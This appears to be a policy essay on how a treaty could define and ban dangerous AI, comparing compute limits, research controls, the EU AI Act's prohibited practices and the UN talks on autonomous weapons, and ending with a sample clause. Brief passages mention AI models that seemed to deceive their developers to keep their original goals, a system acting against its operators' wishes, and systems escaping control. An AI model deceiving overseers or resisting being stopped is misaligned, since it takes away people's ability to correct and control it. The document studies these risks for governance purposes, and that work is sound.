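The closest precedent for Article VIII is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their material secret by default until officials decided to release it, even if private researchers discovered it themselves. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. A treaty that banned the publication of AI methods would raise the same question in American courts.

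Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions. Their other example is the export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. Those rules did not stop strong encryption from spreading, and it now protects ordinary web traffic. Nuclear secrecy has had an advantage that cryptography controls lacked, because someone who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build one. AI research falls somewhere between the two, because a new training method requires chips, which states can track, but an experimenter may need only a few.

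At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out the most dangerous work, such as copying DNA from highly infectious organisms. Scientists will sometimes accept limits on their own field, as they did then, but those biologists largely agreed about the danger. AI researchers are more divided, and many work for companies that profit from the research. The draft therefore also cites a centre, set up in 1994, that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not need to sell their skills elsewhere.

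### Objections and replies

Critics can object that banning ideas is more intrusive than banning machines. Article VIII could make it illegal to teach a class or publish a proof, and governments could use the same powers against people they dislike. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but reply that better methods would otherwise defeat the compute limit. They also argue that superintelligence itself could concentrate power more than the treaty would. Scher's later paper warns that, without adequate safeguards, inspectors' tools could be used for political repression. It considers whistleblowing minimally invasive but says that some other tools would have to be implemented extremely carefully. The case for accepting that risk depends on superintelligence being as dangerous as MIRI believes, so it will not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence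 is remote.

The wording is also open to criticism, because "materially advance" and "dramatically reduce" have no numbers attached. Scher and colleagues propose that the Research Controls division answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundary, as US officials do for nuclear secrets. Exact wording can cause problems too. In a survey described by Bodkin and colleagues, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. Drafters can reduce the harm from vague terms by limiting punishment to people who ignored a ruling or concealed their work.

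Article VIII could also block research that makes AI safer. Developers began training language models on human ratings partly so that the models would follow instructions, and the same technique made chatbots far more useful. The division would have to decide whether a similar discovery was safety research or a capability advance, when it could be both. Some researchers hope AI systems will do much of the safety research themselves, so that only a short pause is necessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and systems able to solve it may already be dangerous. They would still allow safety evaluations, but the draft has no general exemption for safety research. A drafter could add one for work on existing models that doesn't improve their performance on an agreed set of tests.

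The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could verify that small teams were complying. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview many of the critical staff. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. But Scher and colleagues concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Tracking researchers also becomes less useful as AI takes over their work, because a hidden project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any experts.

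## Prohibiting uses: the EU's banned practices and the autonomous weapons talks

A ban on uses forbids people to do certain things with AI, such as scoring citizens or letting a weapon choose whom to kill, whatever system they use. It does not restrict researchers or their methods. The European Union has the most developed law of this kind, with large fines for companies that break it. At the United Nations, states have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They have agreed on a description of those weapons but not on a treaty.

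### The practices that Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act originally listed eight practices, which have been illegal since 2 February 2025.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | Same |
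| Social scoring | Only if it leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection is outside the ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
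| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, trade union membership, beliefs or sexuality | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces for law enforcement | Three permitted objectives |

None of these bans depends on how much computation was used to train a system, unlike the Act's presumption about the most capable general-purpose models. The bans can apply even to a program small enough to run on a phone.

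The first seven bans apply to companies that sell a system as well as to people who use it, so a regulator can act before a customer harms anyone. The two bans on distorting behaviour apply when distortion is the "objective, or the effect" of the system, so the regulator doesn't have to prove what the company intended. These two bans also require the harm to be significant, so they would probably prohibit an app that drew gambling addicts into losing their savings, but not one that talked people into buying an expensive phone case.

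### Two of the bans taken apart

A drafter can separate a use ban into an act, a purpose, an effect and an exception. Two of the EU's bans combine these elements quite differently.

| | Social scoring | Live identification by police |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Selling the system, putting it into service or using it | Using it |
| Purpose | Evaluating or classifying people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics | Law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces |
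| Effect | Unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour | None needed |
| Exception | None in the article | Three objectives, with prior authorisation |

Suppose a city council gives residents a score based on parking fines and overdue library books, then moves people with low scores down the waiting list for housing. This is illegal because parking and library records have nothing to do with housing. If the council only stopped people with overdue books from borrowing more, it would be using library records for a library decision, and a court would have to consider whether the treatment was proportionate. A bank that judges loan applicants by their repayment history is normally outside the ban.

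The software could be identical in all three cases, so an inspector would learn little from the weights and would have to find out where the data came from and what happened to the people with low scores. The effect element protects ordinary credit scoring, but it also lets a government compile scores on everyone as long as it doesn't yet treat anyone badly because of them. A drafter who feared the scores themselves could delete that element, but the ban would then need exceptions for banks, insurers and perhaps schools that grade pupils.

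The ban on live identification applies even when the use causes no harm. A police force breaks it by scanning a crowd without a permitted reason, even if the scan identifies nobody. Companies may still sell the equipment. Shops that scan customers' faces fall outside this ban, but data protection law applies to them.

Police may use live identification to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third permitted use is finding a suspect in a serious crime. The crime must be one of 16 kinds listed in an annex, such as murder or armed robbery, and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

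Even then, the exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. A court or independent authority must authorise each use, and must consider limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours and delete everything if the request is rejected. These conditions work much like the type and quantity limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since an officer who claims a permitted purpose must also show that the search fits it.

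The clause's weakest term is "real-time". It includes short delays, so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a minute, but the Act doesn't define how long a short delay can last. Police may search recorded footage later under lighter rules. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people at banned events, with the Budapest Pride march in mind. Attending a march is not on the EU's list of serious offences, so scanning the crowd live would break Article 5. If police filmed the march and searched the footage the next day, the ban on real-time use would not apply, but the effect on someone deciding whether to attend would be much the same.

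### Fines, exclusions and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so the maximum for one with a turnover of €10 million is €700,000. Each member state decides to what extent public authorities can be fined, so a government could exempt its police from fines for breaking the ban on live identification, which applies only to law enforcement.

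The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. The exclusion probably made the law easier for governments to accept, but a treaty with the same exclusion would not cover intelligence agencies, which have some of the strongest reasons to track people.

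Enforcement of Article 5 has barely begun. Fines became possible in August 2025, and many member states missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities that would impose them. By early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced a fine for a prohibited practice. Companies may have dropped the practices, or authorities may not have looked for violations.

Fines under an older law, the GDPR, show what enforcement might involve. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of billions of faces from online photographs. Article 5 now prohibits much the same conduct. France, Italy and Greece had already fined the company. Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. A treaty could help because the company's home state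 would have promised to stop the conduct.

### The ban on nudification apps

According to the European Commission, another ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 that also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Its late addition shows a weakness of any list of banned uses, since each new abuse needs an amendment.

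An app advertised for undressing people is easy to recognise, but a general image generator can often produce the same picture on request. If a ban covered only systems designed for nudification, sellers could rename their apps as photo editors. The blinding-laser protocol has the same weakness. A ban on every system capable of producing such images would cover many ordinary image generators. A middle option would be to allow general generators only with reasonable safeguards against such requests, and to punish anyone who deliberately gets round them. Inspectors could test the safeguards on a company's website but could do little about an open model that someone runs at home.

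### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, which decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument and adopted its final report in September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the report gives a four-part working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description in full.

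| Words in paragraph 25 | What they include | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Weapons spread over several machines | How loose the connection can be |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Systems that can do this, whatever their designers intended | Whether a part that could merely contribute is covered |
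| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Systems that can kill | Systems that can only injure people or damage objects |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Systems that attack on their own | How much a person must do to count as intervening |

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained just before the report's adoption that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or main function but did not adopt them. The capability test is the opposite of the blinding-laser protocol's approach, and it stops a manufacturer from escaping the description by calling an autonomous weapon a surveillance drone.

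The chair also explained how the description treats targets that people have chosen themselves. If a commander identifies a particular column of tanks and sends a missile after it, the missile apparently falls outside the description, because the commander has determined the specific group of targets. A drone ordered to attack any tank it finds in a valley falls within the description, because the drone selects which objects to attack, even though a person wrote "tank" in its instructions.

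Sari mainly criticizes the words "operating together", which replaced the earlier drafts' requirement that the parts be "functionally integrated". Under the earlier wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. Different machines may do each job the next day. EJIL: Talk! concludes that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon, and that a sensor might need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute. The chair maintained that the new words meant the same as the old ones.

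The word "functionally" was never very settled. The chair had only recently added it when he presented the draft to delegations early in 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

Another objection is that autonomy has no natural boundary. Horowitz and Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They note that the United States has had air defences since the 1980s, including the Patriot missile system, that can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. Patriot missiles can also kill people, and killed three allied airmen by mistake in 2003. If the system's automatic mode meets the description in paragraph 25, a ban on everything in that paragraph would outlaw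 a weapon that several countries rely on to stop missiles.

### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Most proposals therefore have two parts. They would ban autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully and put conditions on the others. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, shows how this might work. (GGE stands for the group of governmental experts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

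The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It also prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as that law requires. States would not be allowed to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully, but could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing defences. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows states to keep small amounts of poison.

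These prohibitions add little to existing law, under which an indiscriminate weapon is already illegal. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for two rules that would add more. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers them, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

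The second rule is well drafted because it relies on objects whose status rarely changes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to its normal route. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning and protected by the afternoon, and a machine that received its instructions in the morning might not detect the change. A warship remains a military object all day. An inspector could also check the list of objects a weapon recognises, which is easier than testing whether it would respond correctly to a changing situation.

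The first rule exists because soldiers can surrender or fall wounded, and then nobody may attack them. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could be used against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. A supporter of autonomous weapons might reply that exhausted soldiers also misread surrenders. Russia told a meeting that September that autonomous weapons have great advantages and could reduce the harm done in war, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Whether machines would make fewer mistakes than people is partly a factual question, but even if they did, the ICRC's ethical and proliferation concerns would remain.

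For weapons outside the ban, the December draft sets conditions. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The system must not significantly change its own mission through learning during use, and operators must be able to deactivate it in time or it must disable itself. A treaty could turn these conditions into a prohibition:

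> No Party shall use a weapon system that selects its own targets unless a named commander has fixed in advance the types of target, the area, the duration and the maximum number of attacks, and the system cannot alter those limits.

Investigators could compare the recorded orders with what the weapon did. This would work best after a battle, and only if the state kept honest records and shared them.

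The final report kept restrictions on systems that can't comply with humanitarian law. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States. The ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential a few weeks earlier. Without the references to design and development, the text gives inspectors less to check before a weapon reaches the battlefield.

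### Human control or human judgement

The states agree that people must have some role, but the wording varies. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". The US military's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The December draft combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the final report affirms that complying with the law requires both.

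Suppose a commander launches 20 drones with orders to destroy any air defence radar within a certain area for two hours. The commander may meet a standard of judgement by carefully considering, before launch, what is in the area and how reliable the drones are, without having to watch them afterwards. A standard of control might also require the ability to follow the drones and call them back, which an enemy could prevent by jamming the radio link. If control means approving every attack, the drones are no longer autonomous weapons under paragraph 25, so the standard would ban all autonomous weapons while appearing only to regulate them.

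Governments that accepted the same wording said they interpret it differently. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Russia said that each state should choose its own methods of control. Austria wants humans to always remain in control and warned against many national interpretations. Unlike the negotiators of the nuclear test ban, these governments don't agree on what their central term means, so a treaty that required "human control" without further conditions would probably ban different things in different countries.

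A standard based on control is also hard to apply to systems that only recommend targets. As the Council on Foreign Relations article explains, some armies use AI to suggest targets, then people decide whether to attack and pass the orders to the weapons' operators. Horowitz and Kahn say these are not weapon systems. But an officer might approve a hundred suggestions an hour with little time to check any of them, and paragraph 25 refers to intervention without specifying how careful it must be. To address this, a drafter would need to regulate the decision, for example by requiring officers to see the evidence for each target and record a reason.

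### What states agreed in November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. They agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoeni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. States could therefore finish by 2028 with either a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

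| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol |
| ICRC | A binding instrument, with the two extra rules on people and military objects |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate within the convention that could attract broad support |
| China | A mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus, and continued development of rules |
| Türkiye | No step towards a binding instrument |
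| Russia | More expert discussion and no additional prohibitions |
| United States and Israel | No binding rules |

The positions of Austria, Britain, China, Türkiye and Russia come from their statements in September. Support for binding rules grew quickly that autumn. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 voting members of the convention, about 55 per cent of its voting membership. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, although supporting a binding instrument is not quite the same as supporting immediate talks.

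Majority support is not enough under the consensus rule. According to Reuters, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Some observers now suggest negotiating outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The supporters could then agree on a stronger ban, but the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the countries whose weapons it would most need to cover, would probably stay out.

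The two-part approach survived, and Thoeni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. The experts had already spent three years on a similar question, and Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle the outstanding issues. Thoeni called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, while an unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

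### For and against banning uses

The best argument for banning uses is that the ban targets conduct close to the harm. A ban on scoring people restricts only those who score them, whereas a compute limit applies equally to a large translation model and a large hacking model. The victim, such as a tenant refused a flat, usually notices the harm and can complain to a court. Regulators also don't need to predict what a model will be able to do.

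Prohibiting uses also leaves research free. A hospital, university or chatbot company can train any model it likes as long as nobody uses it for a banned purpose. Governments as well as scientists care about this freedom. When Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' report, it insisted that nothing in the text should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

Better algorithms don't weaken a use ban either. If a face-recognition program that once needed a data centre now runs on a phone, Article 5 still applies to it, as it would to a program built with a technique nobody has invented yet. This is an important advantage for regulating autonomous weapons, whose software is mostly narrow and small. Horowitz and Kahn write that it isn't yet clear how large language models would add operational value to such weapons. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would miss nearly all of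 the systems the Geneva talks are about.

Critics reply that a use ban acts late, because everything needed to violate it can legally exist beforehand and the last step may be quick. A drone that waits for a person's approval before firing might need only a software update to attack on its own. The two versions can look identical, so an inspector would have to examine the code. Türkiye's statement also rejected any reading of the report that would require states to share source code or training data. A government losing a war could install the update overnight, when it had the most reason to break the ban and was least willing to admit inspectors.

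A ban can also cover stages before use. Article 5 bans the sale of most of the systems it names, and a weapons treaty could also ban production and stockpiling. But this requires some way to recognise a banned system before anyone uses it, which is fairly easy for an app sold for digitally undressing people in photos and much harder for software with many legitimate uses.

The other serious objection is that use bans don't cover a system that acts against its operators' wishes, as in the Hugging Face case, or a company that trains a dangerous model and only studies it internally. The December draft on weapons says that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and people, not on machines. That is a sensible rule about responsibility, but it doesn't protect anyone from a system that nobody can stop.

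Running a system is a use, so drafters could extend a ban on uses to address part of the risk of losing control of AI. A clause might forbid anyone to give an AI system authority over nuclear launch or unsupervised control of a power grid. Governments could apply this to existing systems, and it would reduce the damage a badly behaved system could do. It wouldn't help if the system broke into the grid without permission. People who think such break-ins are unlikely will see a ban on dangerous roles as most of what is needed, while those who expect very capable systems to escape their operators will see it as a useful extra at best.

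How much the lateness matters depends on whether a violation can be remedied. If a council unlawfully scores its tenants, a court can stop it, the tenants can get compensation and other councils will see the penalty. Regulators can learn from early cases and still prevent most of the harm. A person killed by an autonomous weapon can't be compensated, but a prosecution might deter the next unlawful attack. If the first violation could start an epidemic or release a system that nobody can shut down, there may be no later cases to deter. A drafter who takes that possibility seriously has to prohibit something that happens before use.

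## What could play the part of toxicity, and how to assemble a definition

A compute limit applies earlier than a ban on uses usually does, but it is much less closely connected to the harm. The table compares all six candidates on the five tests.

| Object of the ban | Covers unlike and future cases? | Tracks the harm? | Can inspectors check before harm occurs? | Stays valid as technology changes? | Leaves permitted activity alone? |
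|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a compute limit | Partly: any design that needs a large run, but not small specialised models | Loosely: compute stands in for capability, and capability for danger | Yes at large sites, poorly at sites with a few dozen chips | No: better methods make the number too high every year | Partly: spares small models but stops large harmless ones |
| Model weights | No: misses an equally able model that someone trains independently | Partly: the file is harmless until someone runs it | Rarely: a hidden copy needs only a disk | Partly: distillation leaves no trace in the file | Mostly, though researchers lose access to listed models |
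| Specified capabilities | Partly: any design, but only the dangers on the list | Well, if the test resembles the harm | Partly: only once the model exists, and testers can miss an ability | Mostly: a dangerous skill stays dangerous when it gets cheaper | Partly: hacking skill is hard to separate from programming |
| Superintelligence by name | Yes, in principle | Well for loss of control, badly for misuse and abuse of rights | No: inspectors have nothing to measure | Yes, because the words don't depend on a method | Unclear: states could read the term narrowly or broadly |
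| Techniques and automated research | An approved list does, a banned list doesn't | Loosely: research does harm only through later models | Partly: code at declared sites, but not small teams | Only with constant review | Badly: a medical method may also improve general models |
| Uses | Yes, whatever the system | Very well | Rarely: the last step can be a software update | Yes | Very well |

The candidates that match the harm most closely are hard to check in advance. Large training runs are the easiest to check, but a ban on them needs a numerical threshold that somebody keeps revising. A drafter could combine the two approaches, as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad definition with lists for inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat that convention as a model for AI because it governs ingredients and factories that have both peaceful and hostile uses. In their comparison,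 AI infrastructure corresponds to the ingredients and factories, so the drafter still has to find something that corresponds to toxicity.

### Candidates for a unifying property

Very different chemicals are toxic, their toxicity causes the harm, and a laboratory can measure that toxicity before anyone uses the chemical. A counterpart to toxicity in AI would need all three features.

General cognitive capability is an obvious candidate. A model that reads, plans and programs well can apply those skills to hacking, weapons or the design of its successor, so one property would account for several dangers. The campaign group PauseAI's proposed threshold refers to models expected to be more capable than GPT-4, though Scholefield and colleagues report that the group admits capabilities are hard to predict. But a protein model with no general ability might help someone design a toxin, while a very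 capable general model might only be used to tutor schoolchildren. The ban would also need so many exceptions that it would prohibit little. Most chemical products don't need to be poisonous to people, but nearly every customer of a general model is paying for its general capability.

Capacity for mass harm has a long history in arms control. *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011) recounts that in 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect". Those weapons have little in common except how many people they can kill, so this property is the closest match to toxicity in scope. But the commission dealt with conventional arms and needed the definition only to mark the limits of its own work, and no inspector had to apply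 it. A bomb's effect also depends mostly on the bomb, whereas a model's depends on who is using it, what equipment they have and how well the target is defended. Read literally, the property would cover the software that controls a dam, because its failure could drown a town, but would miss a system that ended human control without killing anyone.

Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence better explains why so many capable systems are harmless. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* rates AlphaFold as strong only in intelligence, GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learns games, as strong in both. Under his proposal, developers could train a system strong in one property without telling anyone, but would have to register a system strong in two and get advance approval for one strong in all three. These tiers suit someone worried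 about loss of control, but a biology model that only answers questions would fall in the lightest tier even if its answers helped a poisoner. Aguirre also relies on a compute cap, not the three properties, for the prohibition itself.

For people worried about losing control of AI, a system's ability to escape control is very close to the harm itself. This ability doesn't depend on how the system works or how clever it is, and tests of self-replication already measure part of it. But a definition based on it would miss an obedient model that designs a pathogen on request, and would include an ordinary computer worm, which can spread beyond its author's reach without any intelligence. It is also harder to establish whether a model would try to escape than whether it could. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments in which advanced models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid losing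 their original goals, and note that people dispute whether models would behave this way in ordinary use. They call the nature of such dangerous properties "murky and contested", but think a law might name one directly if models began to show it clearly.

Training compute is the only one of the five that an inspector can count before the system exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a model's properties. Scholefield and colleagues describe problems with the alternatives: the number of parameters rises with compute anyway and is harder to monitor, model designs are hard to quantify, and there is no standard measure of training data quality. But compute, unlike toxicity, does not itself cause harm, and a developer who finds a way to use less of it may still produce the same model. A compute threshold would therefore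 miss a small model distilled from a dangerous one and include a huge translation model.

None of the five does everything that toxicity does. Capacity for mass harm and escape from control are the best candidates for a general criterion because they describe the harm and together cover misuse and loss of control. Inspectors can't measure either reliably, so a definition based on them would need compute counts and capability tests to be usable.

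### The case for banning a list

If AI has no counterpart to toxicity, a treaty could list what it bans and add new dangers as they appear. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* recommends roughly this, with a precise threshold for each item. Governments signing the treaty and developers subject to it would then know what it prohibits.

Diplomats had much the same argument in the 1970s about weapons that did not exist yet. In September 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against new types of weapons of mass destruction. Its draft, attached to the UN General Assembly's *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975), left the banned weapons undefined; they were "to be specified through negotiations on the subject".

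The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 2926 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976) describes three meetings held the following April to discuss the proposal. The main Soviet expert, Fokin, warned that a list of known ideas could omit more threatening weapons that emerged later, but conceded that the treaty needed some kind of definition. When Western delegates kept asking what the treaty would ban, the Soviet delegates answered that other countries had an obligation to help supply the content. Suggestions from the Soviet and East German experts ranged from infrasound to "ethnic weapons" that would harm only people with certain genes. The American mission reported a general feeling that the proposal "still lacked essential definition and substance".

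In 1977 the Soviet Union added an annex with four kinds of weapon, according to Zaleski, but Western governments still refused to ban unspecified future ones. In 1978 a special session of the General Assembly reached a compromise that states should work towards prohibiting new types in general, could conclude agreements on particular types once someone identified them, and should keep the question under review. Negotiators then concentrated on weapons that scatter radioactive material, for which the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint proposal in 1979. Ten years later the negotiators had made no substantive progress, after long disagreement over whether the treaty should also cover attacks on nuclear plants.

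The Soviet proposal shows the risk of relying on a general criterion without concrete examples, since governments are unlikely to give up something that the proposal's sponsors can't describe. It is weaker evidence in favour of lists, because the same governments then failed to agree on a list with only one item.

A list works well for AI when people already know the dangers and adding an item late does limited damage, as with the EU's banned practices. It works badly if a new method could create a danger before states can amend the list. The chemical convention has a general criterion for such cases. A general criterion would be less effective in an AI treaty because, without a measurable property, states would argue more about whether an unlisted system met it. A drafter who expects those arguments to paralyse the treaty has good reason to prefer the list alone.

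### A sample clause

The following illustration follows the form of Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention and is not a recommendation. All its numbers are placeholders, mostly from the MIRI draft.

> **1. Prohibition.** No Party shall develop, possess, transfer or use a prohibited AI system, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so.
>
> **2. General criterion.** A prohibited AI system is any AI system, however made, that meets either of these tests with its safeguards removed:
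> (a) *Mass harm.* It could cause mass deaths or substantially help someone to cause them, unless its holder intends it only for permitted purposes, and its type and scale are consistent with those purposes.
> (b) *Escape.* It could keep operating while people try to stop it.
>
> **3. Compute presumption.** The Parties shall presume that a model is capable of mass harm and escape if its developer trains it with more than 10²⁴ FLOP after this Agreement takes effect, or if it is an older model and receives more than 10²³ FLOP of further training in total. For models trained with more than 10²² FLOP, the count includes the training of any other model that supplied over a tenth of the training data. A developer may rebut the presumption of escape before training by showing that the model will perform only a narrow range of tasks.
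>
> **4. Schedules.** Schedule 1 lists dangerous capabilities, with a test and a pass mark for each. A system that reaches a pass mark has that capability. Schedule 2 lists techniques that nobody may use without approval, including research by AI systems on how to train general-purpose models. The technical body may amend both schedules. The schedules do not limit paragraph 2.
>
> **5. Permitted purposes.** Permitted purposes are medicine, science, education, industry and other peaceful work, and protection against weapons and dangerous AI. They do not include making general-purpose models more capable.
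>
> **6. Scale.** Scale means the number of copies working on a common task, their combined computing speed, and the number of people with access. Nobody may run a system faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a common task without approval.

The exception for permitted purposes applies only to the test for mass harm. A peaceful purpose is a good reason to hold a model that might also help with weapons, but it doesn't protect anyone from a model that people can't stop. If the exception applied to both tests, a company could train a model of any size by declaring that it was for education.

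"Type" needs a more careful definition here than in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A waterworks needs chlorine in particular, but a recipe app doesn't need a model that also understands virology, so a strict reading would exclude most general models from ordinary work. The drafter could define type as the version of a model on offer. A company would then offer the public a version with safeguards and give vetted laboratories one without them. Safeguards would help to justify a system, but it would still need a justification. Open models would be harder to justify, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

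Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention also offers a way to measure scale. It defines a factory's capacity as the most it could make under the best conditions, or as the output it was designed for if nobody has tested that. An AI treaty could likewise measure a system by the top speed of the chips assigned to it, so that an operator could not escape the limit by promising to run them slowly.

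Because people already have older models, the presumption doesn't apply to them unless someone trains them further. Article II also puts some old weapons in a separate category, including those made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated too far to use. Model weights don't deteriorate, so an older model stays subject to the general criterion and could become illegal if testers later found a dangerous ability in it.

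The clause doesn't define AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft's definition may be too broad and should not cover things like spellcheckers. They kept it broad because banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to look for other routes to superintelligence.

### Five invented cases

| Case | General criterion | Compute presumption | Schedules | Purpose and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
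| Protein model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Applies if the model could help with a weapon | Applies, for a reason unrelated to its danger | Apply only after a biology test | Allow it in a vetted laboratory |
| General model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP on a stronger model's outputs | Unclear before testing | Applies only because the stronger model's training counts | Apply if it reaches a pass mark | Can't excuse it |
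| Older open model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Unclear before testing | Applies | Apply if it reaches a pass mark | Can't excuse it |
| Existing model used to design a weapon | Applies | Misses it | Apply if the tests suit the weapon | The purpose removes the exception |
| Thousands of copies of an existing model doing AI research | Applies only if the model itself is dangerous | Misses it | Apply, because Schedule 2 lists the technique | Apply above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

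The developer of the protein model could rebut the presumption of escape, since the model only predicts and designs proteins. The presumption of mass harm would remain, so inspectors would ask what the laboratory needs the model for and who can use it. Approval seems likely for medical research, which the MIRI draft also permits.

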